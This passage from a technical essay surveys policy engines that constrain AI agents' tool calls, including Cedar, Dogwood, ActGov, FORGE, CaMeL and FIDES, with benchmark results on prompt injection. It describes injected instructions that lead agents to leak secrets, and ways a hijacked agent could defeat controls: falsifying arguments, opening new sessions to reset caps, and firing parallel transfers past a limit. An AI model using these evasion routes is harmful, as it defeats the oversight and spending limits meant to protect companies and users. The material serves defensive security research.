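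Cedar was also 43 to 81 times faster than Rego in tests run mostly by Amazon employees. The difference matters little for agents, though, because both engines take negligible time compared with a language model writing a tool call. In a file-sharing example with 50 users, Rego's median time was 676 microseconds and Cedar's was 5.

In 2024 AWS hired the security firm Trail of Bits to assess the threats to Cedar, Rego and a third language, OpenFGA. *Security Benchmarking Authorization Policy Engines*, from the access-control company Teleport, describes the result as a static threat model. Teleport and the security firm Doyensec then developed that model into 27 test cases, of which Rego failed 18 and Cedar failed 4.

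These totals are weak evidence. Seven of the Rego results and nine of the Cedar results were predicted rather than measured. Rego also failed a scaling test with 1,000 sets but passed it with 10,000 and 100,000, which suggests a problem with the test. Teleport discourages using the framework to rank engines. The individual cases are more useful. Rego failed tests on undefined values, which the launch rule's default guards against. Both languages failed the case that requires deny rules to hold when a runtime error occurs, although Cedar's result is a prediction. That prediction agrees with Cedar's decision rule, which ignores a forbid that ends in an error.

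The choice between Rego and Cedar therefore depends on what the rule examines. Rego suits configuration files, which can contain lists within lists. A tool call usually has a few typed arguments, so Cedar's limits matter little and its analysis is useful. A more serious restriction is that Cedar keeps no record of earlier calls, so it would allow two refunds of 450 dollars in a row. According to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*, AgentCore now covers such cases with Dogwood, a language that adds conditions on earlier calls and accepts every valid Cedar policy.

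### What the proofs leave open

The solver only compares rules with other rules, so it cannot check whether a rule matches what the company wants. Cedar's documentation makes the developers responsible for correct evaluation and users responsible for policies that implement their intentions. Amazon's refund example, with its mismatch at exactly 500 dollars, would pass every check described so far. If someone wrote the intended rule in Cedar, the solver would find the difference. But that person would first have to translate the intention correctly, as would a language model drafting the policy from English.

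The proofs also cover only what happens after a request reaches the engine, so they do not cover a refund that bypasses the gateway. AWS likewise limits its claim to tool traffic that goes through the gateway.

Even when a call goes through the gateway, the engine does not check whether the request's contents are true. In the example, the agent looks up the order and passes its age as an argument. A hijacked or careless agent could pass 12 for an order that is 120 days old. The forbid rule would then not match, and the engine, applying the rules correctly to a false age, would allow the refund.

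A policy can safely check the refund amount because the tool pays whatever amount the argument specifies, so an agent that writes 450 to get past the cap also gets a refund of 450. But the order's age only describes the order, so a false age can pass the check without changing the order. A rule in AWS's post forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date and takes that date from the tool call's arguments. The rule protects the shop only if the refund tool compares the date with the order records.

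### Facts that the model cannot write

The login token is a better source for the role. In AWS's sample code, ordinary software puts the token in a header of the web request, separate from the arguments, so the model cannot invent or change the role in the token as long as it has no tool for reading or replacing the token. The gateway must also require a token. AWS's getting-started tutorial turns this check off for simplicity but advises against doing so in production.

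A policy can check a value that the model writes against a trusted one. Suppose a customer logs in to a shop's support chat and the agent acts with that customer's token. A permit could stop the agent from opening someone else's record by requiring that `context.input.customerId` equal `principal.getTag("customer_id")`, because an injected instruction can change the argument but not the tag.

Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, make the general case for this separation. An agent that works with a person's credential inherits the person's access but not their judgment in using it. In their example, an agent has to summarise issues from one engineering project but holds a credential for many, and the issue tracker accepts reads from all of them. Only a policy that takes the agent's assignment into account can distinguish the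 reads the task needs from the others. The policy cannot rely on the agent to report its assignment, because injected text could change the report.

In their design, the platform attaches the agent's identity to every call, outside the arguments, and a proxy uses that identity to select the rules. The data owner writes a policy that limits what any agent may do, and a second policy can narrow this for a particular agent. If an agent could state its own identity, it could avoid its narrower policy and do everything the owner allows. Millstone and colleagues prove that the agent's policy can never add to what the owner's policy permits. The proof requires, among other things, that the platform supply the identity and that every call go through the proxy.

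Millstone and colleagues base each policy decision on five inputs, (*A*, *a*, *o*, *x*, *h*): the agent's identity, the action, the resource, the arguments and the trusted external state. The model proposes the action, resource and arguments, but the identity and external state come from elsewhere. In the refund example, the order's age belongs in *h*. The proxy would get it from the shop's database, so a false 12 in the arguments would have no effect. A manager's approval belongs outside the arguments for the same reason. They require the approval to arrive through a channel that the agent can neither read nor forge, and to apply to the exact request that is waiting.

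AgentCore's Cedar policies support only part of this. They can use the token's tags, the arguments and the current time, but not a shop's order records. The shop in the example would have to make the refund tool look up the order's date and refuse refunds on old ones, which moves that rule out of the policy files and back into application code.

Trusted inputs must also be correct. Software called a connector translates each tool call into the terms of the policy, and if it omits a field, it leaves a gap in enforcement. This design shifts trust from the model to ordinary software, which people can at least inspect and test.

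Millstone and colleagues tested their design with four models on simulated versions of Jira, an issue tracker, and ServiceNow, a system for managing IT requests. A run counted as a failure if protected data reached the model, a protected value appeared in the answer, or a forbidden change went through. Agents failed in 57.6% of runs with six data-handling rules in the prompt, and adding the external boundary reduced this to 0.2%. The share of tasks completed also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%, partly because the test set included tasks that the policy was supposed to block.

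These results support enforcement outside the model, but they do not measure the value of trusted identity, because no configuration removed only that feature. Much of the benefit came from editing what the tools returned. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, a version that could only block calls, narrow queries and drop whole records prevented failure in 46.7% of runs, while the full version, which also hid fields and masked text, prevented it in all of them. A permitted request can return a record containing a password, and a Cedar rule about the request's arguments cannot prevent this.

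Even the full version leaked information in one run. An agent filtered records by a hidden email field and reported two matches for "@partner", then one each for "yara" and "singh". Each query was permissible on its own. Rounding the counts would make such leaks harder within a single call, but limiting what an agent can learn from a series of queries requires a record of the earlier ones.

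## Dogwood: rules about sequences of tool calls

Some rules depend on an agent's earlier tool calls, which Cedar does not take into account. A brokerage might require approval before its agent sells a client's shares, a bank might cap the total an agent can transfer in an hour, and a hospital might forbid messages to outside systems once an agent has read a patient's chart.

Amazon released Dogwood, its language for rules about sequences of tool calls, in August 2026. AgentCore enforces these rules at the same gateway as Cedar rules. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, Cedar's automated analysis doesn't work on rules that use the features Dogwood adds.

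### Events, windows and operators

AgentCore keeps a log of events for each session, which is a series of calls that share an identifier. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* lists three kinds of event:

- A `request` event contains a call's arguments. The call that the engine is currently deciding on already counts as one.
- A `response` event contains the arguments and the result. AgentCore adds it after the tool returns successfully.
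- An `error` event contains the arguments of a call that a policy denied or that failed in the tool.

A temporal condition searches this log over a time window. Write *t* for the time of the current call, *w* for the length of the window, and A and B for descriptions of events. The main operators then work as follows:

- `formerly within w A` holds if an event matching A occurred between *t* − *w* and *t*.
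- `A since within w B` holds if an event matching B occurred at some time between *t* − *w* and *t*, and A has been true at every event after it. A is often a negative, such as "this is not a completed sale".
- `count` gives the number of matching events in the window, and `sum` adds up one of their numerical fields.

These operators come from metric first-order temporal logic. "Metric" refers to the time limits, and "first-order" means that a condition can compare values from different events, such as the stock someone approved and the stock the agent is now trying to sell. All the operators refer only to past events, so the engine can evaluate them before it decides whether to allow a call. InfoQ reports that AWS also plans rules about what must eventually happen. According to Schneider's analysis, a gateway that can only allow or refuse each call cannot enforce such rules.

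Cedar still makes the final decision. Dogwood's interpreter first evaluates each temporal condition against the log and puts the result in a field of the request's context. Cedar then reads that field just as it reads a refund amount, except that the agent cannot write to the field.

### Approval before a share sale

The main example in AWS's *Temporal policies* permits a sale only if a matching approval came within the previous hour. With a gateway name added and the fields reordered, the rule is:

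```
permit (
    principal,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"SellShares",
    resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"brokerage-gateway"
) when temporal {
    formerly within 1h AgentCore::Action::"ApproveSale"::response{
        output.approved: true,
        input.shares: context.input.shares,
        input.stock: context.input.stock,
        eventResource: resource
    }
};
```

Names that begin with `context.input` refer to the sale under evaluation, and the other `input` and `output` names refer to the earlier approval. The last field limits the search to events at the same gateway. Suppose `ApproveSale` returned `approved: true` at 10:00 for 100 shares of a company called Acme, and the agent then tries four sales:

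| Time | Sale requested | Does the approval match? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:20 | 100 Acme | yes | allow |
| 10:30 | 200 Acme | no, the number differs | deny |
| 10:40 | 100 Acme | yes, again | allow |
| 11:05 | 100 Acme | no, it is over an hour old | deny |

The brokerage may not have intended to allow the sale at 10:40. The rule requires a recent approval, but one approval can cover any number of identical sales within the hour.

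The field `output.approved` comes from the tool's result, so the agent cannot set it by writing "approved" into an argument. The tool has to get the answer from a person. If `ApproveSale` returned true whenever the agent called it, the agent could approve its own sales. The company also needs a rule that permits `ApproveSale`. Without one, the engine denies that call, logs it as an error, and never finds the response that the sale rule requires.

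### Three transfers at once

A cap on total transfers involves a choice between `request` and `response` events, and the wrong choice can defeat the cap. This illustrative rule follows the pattern in AWS's documentation and limits transfers to 5,000 dollars an hour:

```
forbid (
    principal,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"Bank___transfer",
    resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"bank-gateway"
) when temporal {
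    exists (spent: Long). (sum a for (a: Long), (p: Timepoint). where (
        formerly within 1h (
            AgentCore::Action::"Bank___transfer"::request{
                input.amount: a, eventResource: resource
            } && tp(p)
        )
    )) == spent && spent > 5000
};
```

The rule adds up the amounts of all transfer requests in the past hour and forbids the current one if the total exceeds 5,000. The variable `p` marks each event's place in the log, so the rule counts two transfers of 2,000 separately.

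Now suppose the agent sends three transfers of 2,000 dollars at the same moment, and the bank takes several seconds to complete each. AgentCore decides on only one request at a time within a session, so it takes them in turn. The table compares the rule above with a version that has `response` in place of `request`:

| Transfer | Sum of requests | Decision | Sum of responses | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
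| first | 2,000 | allow | 0 | allow |
| second | 4,000 | allow | 0 | allow |
| third | 6,000 | deny | 0 | allow |

The bank has not completed any transfer when the engine makes these decisions, so the log contains no responses. The second version therefore lets all 6,000 dollars through. InfoQ takes this example from AWS's announcement and notes that agents routinely issue tool calls in parallel.

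In AgentCore, the `response` version would fail even if the agent waited for each transfer to finish. The current transfer has no response yet, so the sum at the third transfer would be 4,000, which is under the cap. Adding the current amount to the sum would fix that. The corrected rule would pass a test that sends transfers one after another, but three simultaneous transfers would still get past it.

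Summing requests has a smaller drawback. If the gateway allows a transfer and the bank then rejects it, the request stays in the log and counts toward the cap until the hour has passed.

The hospital's rule should also match the request for the chart rather than the response. AgentCore records a response shortly after a call completes, so an agent could receive the chart and send a message before the response appeared in the log. Matching the request blocks messages from the moment the agent asks for the chart.

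Single-use approvals are harder to enforce. AWS's documented pattern permits a transfer if no transfer has been completed `since` the latest approval. The rule has to match responses rather than requests, because otherwise the current request would count as the transfer that used up the approval. This means two simultaneous transfers would both pass on one approval, since neither has finished when the engine checks. AWS advises applications to wait for a response before making a call that depends on it, but a hijacked agent may not wait. A second rule could forbid more than one transfer request a minute, which would prevent this as long as every transfer finishes within the minute.

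### History ends with the session

The caller chooses the session identifier and sends it with each request. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* explains that AgentCore combines it with the caller's authenticated identity, so two users who choose the same identifier have separate histories. If a temporal rule is in force and the identifier is missing, the request fails. But a new identifier starts an empty history, so an agent that has transferred 4,000 dollars could begin another session and transfer 4,000 more. AWS warns that such a limit is not a security control against a determined caller.

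The risk depends on which software sets the identifier. If the agent runs on AgentCore's hosting service, the application sets the identifier on the first request, and AWS carries it through later calls in a signed token that the agent cannot alter. If the agent's code calls the gateway directly, that code chooses the identifier, and a hijacked agent that can change the code can reset its limits. On a gateway that requires no login, everyone who sends the same identifier shares one history, and AWS describes temporal rules there as advisory only.

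AWS recommends one session per conversation, so a user who opens three conversations gets three separate caps. A company could instead give each user a permanent identifier. The cap would then cover all of that user's conversations, but if the agent read a chart for one task, the rules would also block harmless messages in another.

AgentCore also invalidates a policy engine's open sessions when someone adds or updates a temporal policy. The next call in each session fails, and the application has to start a new session with an empty history. The share-sale rule remains safe because the agent has to obtain a new approval. But the transfer cap's total returns to zero, and the hospital's ban lifts even though the chart may still be in the model's context. In general, when the history is lost, a rule that requires an earlier event fails closed, while a rule that requires the absence of one fails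 open.

AgentCore allows 25 temporal policies per engine, three temporal operators per policy and a window of at most 24 hours. The window is too short for a monthly transfer limit. It is also too short for a permanent ban on messages after the agent reads a chart, because the reading drops out of the window after 24 hours and a session can stay open longer than that if the agent keeps using it.

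AWS intends the open-source interpreter for exploring and testing the language, not for production, so a company cannot simply run it to avoid AgentCore's limits. According to InfoQ, a production system would need trustworthy timestamps, authenticated events, durable storage and strict separation between customers' histories. AWS has since announced a Dogwood Local Engine and Strands Box, a set of agent sandboxes that uses Dogwood.

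### What Dogwood gives up

Cedar's solver can compare two policy sets over every possible request because a request is a small, fixed collection of fields. A Dogwood decision also depends on a log that can contain any number of events, so this analysis is lost. AWS gives this as its reason for making Dogwood a separate language instead of extending Cedar. A company can still analyse its plain Cedar rules separately, and anything a plain `forbid` rule blocks stays blocked when the company adds temporal rules.

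AWS's own examples show why the loss matters. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) presents seven controls for a fictional private bank's trading agent, and the published code for several of them does not match the description:

- The cap of 60,000 dollars on trades in one session adds up a cost field from price lookups, not from trades.
- A rule that should withdraw trading rights after 15 minutes without contact from a human adviser has the condition the wrong way round. It permits trades only if there has been no contact.
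- A rule that should restrict trades to the portfolios returned by a client lookup never checks the portfolio number.
- Most of the controls on trades are separate `permit` rules, and a single matching permit is enough to allow a call. An agent that looked up a price in the last 30 seconds could therefore make a 30,000-dollar trade without the approval that another rule is supposed to require.

The basic rate limit and spending cap examples in AWS's reference documentation are `forbid` rules, which no `permit` rule can override.

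A cruder analysis could find some of these errors. Since Cedar receives each temporal condition as a field, a solver could treat each of these fields as an unknown that is either true or false. It would find the unapproved trade by setting "recent price lookup" to true and "approved" to false. It would miss that the cap adds up the wrong events, because that mistake is in how the interpreter computes the field. It would also raise false alarms. If the brokerage shortened its approval window from an hour to 30 minutes, the solver would allow the impossible case of an approval within the last 30 minutes but not within the last hour, so it could not show that the new rule is stricter.

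Companies want rules that can depend on an agent's earlier actions and still be analyzed automatically. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives decidable policy comparison and "a path to temporal policies" as reasons for using Cedar in OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox software for agents. In December 2026, AWS released a preview of Greenlight, a service that uses automated reasoning to find gaps and conflicts in agents' rules (Millward, 2026, *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*). If Greenlight can analyze conditions on earlier actions, it would restore some of the analysis that Dogwood gave up.

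### ActGov: replacing history with a finite summary

*ActGov*, a research paper by Zhang, Peng and colleagues (September 2026), keeps its rules verifiable by having the policy engine read only a fixed set of records, not the history itself. Before each tool call, software summarises the history and the proposed call in these records, each of which has a limited number of possible values. For example, `pending_obligation` shows whether an earlier step left a request for the user's approval unresolved, and `arg_provenance` shows where an argument came from.

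Since there are finitely many combinations of values, a solver can cover them all before deployment. Zhang and colleagues write *r* for a combination of records, *v* for the decision, P for the policy set and A for a safety requirement. The solver, Z3, looks for a solution to:

∃ *r*, *v* : Domain(*r*) ∧ P(*r*, *v*) ∧ ¬A(*r*, *v*)

A solution is a legal combination of records for which the policies' decision violates the requirement. If no solution exists, the policy set meets the requirement for histories of any length, because every history reduces to a legal combination.

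For example, three records could show whether a call sends data out, whether an approval is pending, and whether the arguments came from the user, a trusted tool or an untrusted source, which gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations. Suppose the engine must deny every outgoing call with arguments from an untrusted source. If the policy denied these calls only while an approval was pending, the solver would return the case where such a call is made with no approval pending.

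The summary discards amounts, times, the order of events and which things were involved, unless the designers add records for them. `pending_obligation` shows that an approval is outstanding, but not for which stock, for how many shares or since when. To enforce the 5,000-dollar cap, a designer would have to add a record such as `over_cap` and write ordinary code to compute it. Z3 could then prove that the engine refuses every transfer when `over_cap` is true. But if the code summed responses instead of requests, `over_cap` would be false for all three simultaneous transfers, and the money would leave the account even though the proof was valid.

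ActGov therefore doesn't remove Dogwood's tradeoff. Its proof covers how the rules combine, which is where the error in AWS's example allowed an unapproved trade, but it doesn't cover how the tool-call history is read. Dogwood at least puts that reading in the policy file, in a language with exact definitions, where a reviewer can find the word `response` and question it. Tether, covered later, is a system for shell commands that offers proofs over histories of any length.

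In ActGov, a language model also fills in some of the records, including `arg_provenance`. Zhang and colleagues restrict the model to a fixed list of values, and the engine makes the decision. But a wrong value can still turn a refusal into a permission, and the solver cannot detect the error.

Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov against prompt injection on two benchmarks. AgentDojo covers office work, banking, travel and messaging. AgentDyn has more open-ended tasks, in which the agent often has to take legitimate instructions from outside material. For each benchmark, GPT-5.5 drafted policies over ten rounds using half of the attack cases, people reviewed them, and the researchers tested them on the other half. They then tried each set of policies on the other benchmark. With DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent, the results were:

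| Benchmark | Policies | Utility without attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn | none | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| AgentDyn | developed on AgentDyn | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| AgentDyn | developed on AgentDojo | 10.0% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | none | 87.8% | 6.1% |
| AgentDojo | developed on AgentDojo | 75.5% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | developed on AgentDyn | 22.4% | 0% |

On familiar kinds of task, ActGov stopped nearly all attacks and lowered utility by 12 to 17 percentage points with this model. An earlier system, Progent, did worse than ActGov on AgentDyn, completing 21.7% of tasks. On AgentDojo, it completed more tasks than ActGov (81.6%) and let 0.8% of attacks succeed. Both benchmarks predate ActGov, so nobody designed their attacks to mislead the model that fills in ActGov's records.

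On unfamiliar tasks, the policies blocked the attacks but also most of the legitimate work. The solver does not detect this overblocking, because a policy set that refuses every call satisfies any requirement that certain calls be denied. Zhang and colleagues have to find it by running ordinary tasks, which reveals only the problems that arise in the tasks they chose.

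## FORGE: rules about where an agent's information came from

A log of earlier tool calls records what an agent did and when, but not which of those events could have influenced its next call. Many rules against leaks depend on that information. Suppose an agent emails a summary of a supplier's brochure to someone outside the company. The email is safe if the agent has read only the brochure. But if it has also read confidential merger plans, an email sent with the same tool to the same recipient could contain those plans, because an instruction hidden in the brochure may have led the agent to include them.

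In ActGov, a language model records where a call's arguments came from. FORGE, the research system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, instead uses ordinary software to record each event's provenance, meaning the earlier messages, files and results that may have influenced it. FORGE's rules query this record.

### A rule in Datalog

Authors write FORGE policies in Datalog, the logic language from which Rego derives. A Datalog program contains facts and rules. The fact `SensitiveInput(v5)` states that event v5 brought in sensitive data. A rule derives new facts from existing ones, with `:-` meaning "if" and a comma meaning "and". With the variables renamed, FORGE's policy against leaks is:

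```
Tainted(x) :- UntrustedInput(x).
Tainted(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).

HasSecret(x) :- SensitiveInput(x).
HasSecret(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), HasSecret(y).

Deny(call) :- ExternalSend(call), Tainted(call), HasSecret(call).
```

An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on another tainted event. Because this definition is recursive, the label passes through a chain of dependent events of any length. `HasSecret` works the same way. The last rule denies a call that sends data outside the company if the call has both labels.

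A single label does not trigger the rule. If an agent has read the merger plans but nothing untrusted, it may send them to an outside lawyer, because no outsider could have planted the instruction. A company that also wants to forbid this needs another rule.

Datalog always reaches an answer on a finite set of facts, so the engine can decide on each call before the call runs. Datalog policies, like Rego policies, cannot be analyzed completely the way Cedar policies can, but tools can look for contradictory or redundant rules before deployment.

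### Seven events, one refusal

In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to summarise a vendor's document, which contains an injected instruction to send internal data to an outside address. The table shows the labels that the rules give each event:

| Event | What happens | Tainted | HasSecret |
|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | A system message opens the session | no | no |
| v1 | The user asks for the summary | no | no |
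| v2 | The agent calls `read_file` on the vendor's document | no | no |
| v3 | The file system returns the document | yes | no |
| v4 | The agent calls `read_file` on an internal file | yes | no |
| v5 | The file system returns the sensitive contents | yes | yes |
| v6 | The agent tries to email an outside address | yes | yes |

The engine starts with the facts `UntrustedInput(v3)`, `SensitiveInput(v5)` and `ExternalSend(v6)`, together with the dependencies between events. It derives `Tainted(v3)` directly from `UntrustedInput(v3)`. The agent requested the internal file (v4) after reading the document, so v4 depends on v3 and is tainted too. The result, v5, depends on v4 and inherits the label. The label means only that untrusted text may have influenced the agent's decision to open the internal file; nobody has tampered with the file itself.

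The engine derives `HasSecret(v5)` because v5 is sensitive. The agent had v5 in its history when it wrote the email, so v6 inherits both labels. Since v6 is also an external send, the engine derives `Deny(v6)` and FORGE blocks the email. If the agent had skipped v4 and v5, the engine could not have derived `HasSecret(v6)`, and FORGE would have allowed the same call.

Datalog treats a fact as false if nobody supplied it and no rule derives it. If an administrator forgot to mark the internal file as sensitive, `HasSecret(v6)` would be false, and the policy would allow the email because it allows any action it does not deny.

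### The event graph

FORGE takes its `DependsOn` facts from an event graph, in which an arrow runs from one event to another if the first may have influenced the second. The functions that call models and tools have small wrappers, which report each new event and the events it used. A model's message depends on every message in the history the model received, and a tool's result depends on the message that requested it.

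The graph records possible influence because nobody can reliably tell which parts of its history a language model used. In the example, v6 depends on v3 even if the model ignored the injected text. FORGE errs towards extra arrows because a missing arrow can hide a real influence and let a leak through. However, extra arrows can spread a label too far and make the leak rule block a harmless email.

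Extra arrows are safe only in rules that treat a dependency as a reason to deny an action, and some rules treat it as a reason to allow one. In one of FORGE's case studies, a coding agent may publish its code with `git push` only after a security scan has covered every edit, and an edit counts as covered if a passing scan depends on it. An extra arrow from an edit to a passing scan that never examined it would therefore let the agent publish unchecked code. With correct arrows, the rule worked. The agent wrote code that was open to SQL injection (an attack on databases), and FORGE refused the push until the agent had run the scanner and fixed the flaw.

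The graph also separates agents that work at the same time. Suppose one agent reads a hostile web page while another, which has had no contact with the first, emails a customer. A single log might list the page before the email, but the graph has no path between them, so the email stays untainted. If the first agent then sends the second a message, the label spreads to whatever the second agent does after reading it.

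### How FORGE decides on a call

When an agent requests an action, FORGE takes these steps:

1. It holds the call and finds the message that requested it.
2. It waits until the policy engine's copy of the graph includes that message and everything the message depends on.
3. It collects facts about the tool and its arguments, the user's identity, and the graph.
4. The engine derives everything that follows from these facts and the rules.
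5. If the results include `Deny`, FORGE blocks the call and sends the agent an explanation. If they include only `Allow`, FORGE releases the call. If they include neither, the default applies.

In AgentCore, an agent can act before the log has recorded an earlier response. The wait in step 2 prevents this in FORGE. FORGE numbers each update to the graph, and the engine does not answer until it has received the updates that the call depends on.

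FORGE guarantees that a call the policy denies never runs, provided two conditions hold. The first is complete mediation, Anderson's requirement that the monitor check every relevant action. FORGE's wrappers cover tool calls in several agent frameworks and web requests made through two common Python libraries, but code that opens a raw network connection bypasses them.

The other condition is faithful observation, which means the facts given to the engine correctly describe the events, dependencies and identities. A mislabelled file violates this condition. A function that starts several tasks at once can also violate it, because the engine may decide before all the tasks' events are in the graph.

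The guarantee also does not cover policies that let an agent alter the rules or the running process. This matters for agents that execute code, because FORGE's wrappers run inside the agent's own software.

### No read up, no write down

FORGE can also enforce the rules for classified files that David Bell and Leonard LaPadula formalised in 1973. Files, agents and email recipients each have a level, from unclassified through confidential and secret to top secret. In simplified form, the rules are:

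```
// No read up
Allow(call) :-
    is_tool(call, "read_file"),
    agent_clearance() >= file_level(tool_arg(call, "path")).

// No write down
Allow(call) :-
    is_tool(call, "send_email"),
    recipient_clearance(tool_arg(call, "to")) >= agent_clearance().
```

An agent with secret clearance may read secret files but not top-secret ones, and it may email only people with secret or top-secret clearance. Information therefore cannot pass through the agent to someone with a lower clearance.

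These rules treat the agent as if it had read everything its clearance permits. They do not use the event graph, so a gap in the tracking cannot cause a leak. However, they also block more actions. An agent with top-secret clearance could not email a lunch menu to a colleague with secret clearance, even if it had read nothing else. An operator can reduce this problem by giving each agent the lowest clearance its task needs.

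### Trials on leaks and database access

FORGE's developers tested both kinds of rule on an agent running GPT-4.1-mini. The user asked for a summary of a company's conflicts of interest. The relevant file contained a fake "system update" that claimed executive approval and told the agent to send top-secret merger plans to an outside auditor. Each trial also included a harmless task, in which the agent had to email a summary of a quarterly report to a cleared colleague. The developers ran five trials with each defence:

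| Defence | Leaks | Harmless tasks completed | Mean time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction not to leak data | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5.3 s |
| Clearance rules, agent cleared for secret | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 7.6 s |
| Clearance rules, agent cleared for top secret | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 7.9 s |
| Leak rule using the event graph | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 11.1 s |

With the leak rule in place, the agent read the merger plans and tried six times to send email outside, and FORGE blocked every attempt. The agent with secret clearance never saw the plans, because FORGE refused its requests to list top-secret files.

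Five trials of one attack on a small model cannot show how often written instructions fail in general. Stronger models resist more attacks, but *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a test in which all 13 frontier models complied with some of the attackers' 272,000 attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. FORGE's rule blocks the email no matter how easily the model is fooled.

Another experiment tested access control in MALADE, a system of five agents that assesses whether a class of drugs affects a health outcome. One of the agents queries drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The policy allowed a query only if that agent made it for a user with the right role, after an approval in the agent's current session. The developers ran three questions five times each on GPT-4.1, with and without FORGE. The system made 40 unapproved queries without FORGE, at least one in every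 trial, and none with it. It answered correctly in all 15 trials in both conditions. With FORGE, mean time per trial rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds and mean cost from 5.9 to 7.1 cents.

FORGE blocked 40 attempts in these trials, and the agents then obtained approval and tried again. The refusal message included an instruction to keep requesting approval until they received it. The trials therefore show that FORGE can make agents take a required step first, but not that the approval step would stop a bad query.

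In a separate measurement with 32 agents running at once, the policy check added a median delay of 0.72 milliseconds on the agent's side. Much of the extra time in the trials came from the additional turns the model took after a refusal.

### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading

FORGE monitors an ordinary agent from outside. Two designs from 2025, Google DeepMind's CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES, also change the agent so that untrusted text has less influence on it. Both build on software developer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models. A privileged model plans the task and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools.

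*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains CaMeL with the example of a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder. The privileged model receives only the request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, uses the quarantined model to extract the address, and sends the reminder to that address. An instruction hidden in the email cannot add a step, because the program has already been written. It can still cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address, a weakness that DeepMind's researchers found in Willison's original proposal.

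CaMeL deals with this by giving every value a record of its sources and of who may read it, and values computed from it inherit that record (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the records. For example, a policy can allow an email only if the recipient's address comes from a trusted source. In the reminder example, the address comes from an email, so CaMeL would ask the user to approve the message unless the address was already on a trusted list. Willison worries that people who see many such requests will start approving everything. Someone also has to write and maintain the policies.

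### FIDES: labels and hidden variables

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted". The confidentiality label can be a list of people who may read the data. When the agent combines two items, the result is untrusted if either item was, and only people on both lists may read it. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

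FIDES enforces two main rules. An agent may take a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced the call, and it may send data only to people allowed to read it. In an ordinary agent, one untrusted email taints the whole conversation, so the first rule would block most useful actions.

To avoid this, FIDES puts the untrusted text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about it, such as whether any email contains a meeting request. An answer limited to "yes" or "no" is unlikely to carry an injected instruction, so a policy can let the planning model read it and then create a calendar entry.

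Costa and colleagues prove that this kind of tracking can stop labelled data from flowing directly to a forbidden destination, but their proof doesn't cover what the agent's choices reveal. If an agent posts a routine notice only when a secret merger goes ahead, the notice reveals the merger even though it contains no secret text. A stricter standard, noninterference, requires that nothing an outsider observes depend on secret data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) shows why this is too strict for useful agents. An assistant that answers meeting requests with its user's free times would violate it, because the answers depend on the user's private calendar.

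### The comparison on AgentDojo

The researchers behind FORGE and FIDES both used AgentDojo, one of the benchmarks from the ActGov trials, which has 97 user tasks in four simulated environments. FORGE's developers used GPT-4o and ran each configuration five times on the 97 tasks without attack and on 949 combinations of a task and an attack. In every configuration below, the software repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results:

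| Added defence | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success rate | Mean time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% | 5.93 s |
| tool filter | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% | 6.40 s |
| FIDES's rules, run in FORGE | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% | 10.18 s |
| FORGE's provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% | 7.70 s |

Agents complete more tasks under the provenance policy than under FIDES's rules because the policy checks individual arguments. For example, it allows an agent that has read a hostile email to send money if the user requested a payment and named the recipient. When the user asks the agent to delete the largest file, the policy identifies the largest file from the file listing and compares it with the agent's choice.

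The 33.2% figure understates what FIDES can do because FORGE's developers applied FIDES's rules to AgentDojo's ordinary agent, without the hidden variables that the full system uses to keep untrusted text out of the conversation. In Costa and colleagues' own tests with GPT-4o, the full system completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four environments, against 42% for an ordinary agent under the same kind of policy checks. None of the attacks achieved a goal that the policies prohibited.

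FORGE stopped more attacks than its 0.9% attack success rate reflects. AgentDojo counted 43 successful attacks in 4,745 attacked runs, but in 33 of them FORGE had blocked every call the attacker wanted. The other ten attacks were meant to make the agent recommend a particular hotel in its final answer, and FORGE did not check final answers.

The tool filter is a serious alternative, in which a language model reads the user's request at the start and selects the tools the task needs. The filter let through more attacks than the provenance policy but preserved more utility. However, if it allows a payment tool, it cannot distinguish the user's payment from an attacker's.

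FORGE's policy also misses some attacks. In three runs without the repeated request, an injected instruction told the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris on the dates the user wanted. The policy did not check hotel prices or ratings, so it allowed the booking. Dongol notes that a benchmark of known attacks cannot show that all attacks will fail.

### Proofs and successors

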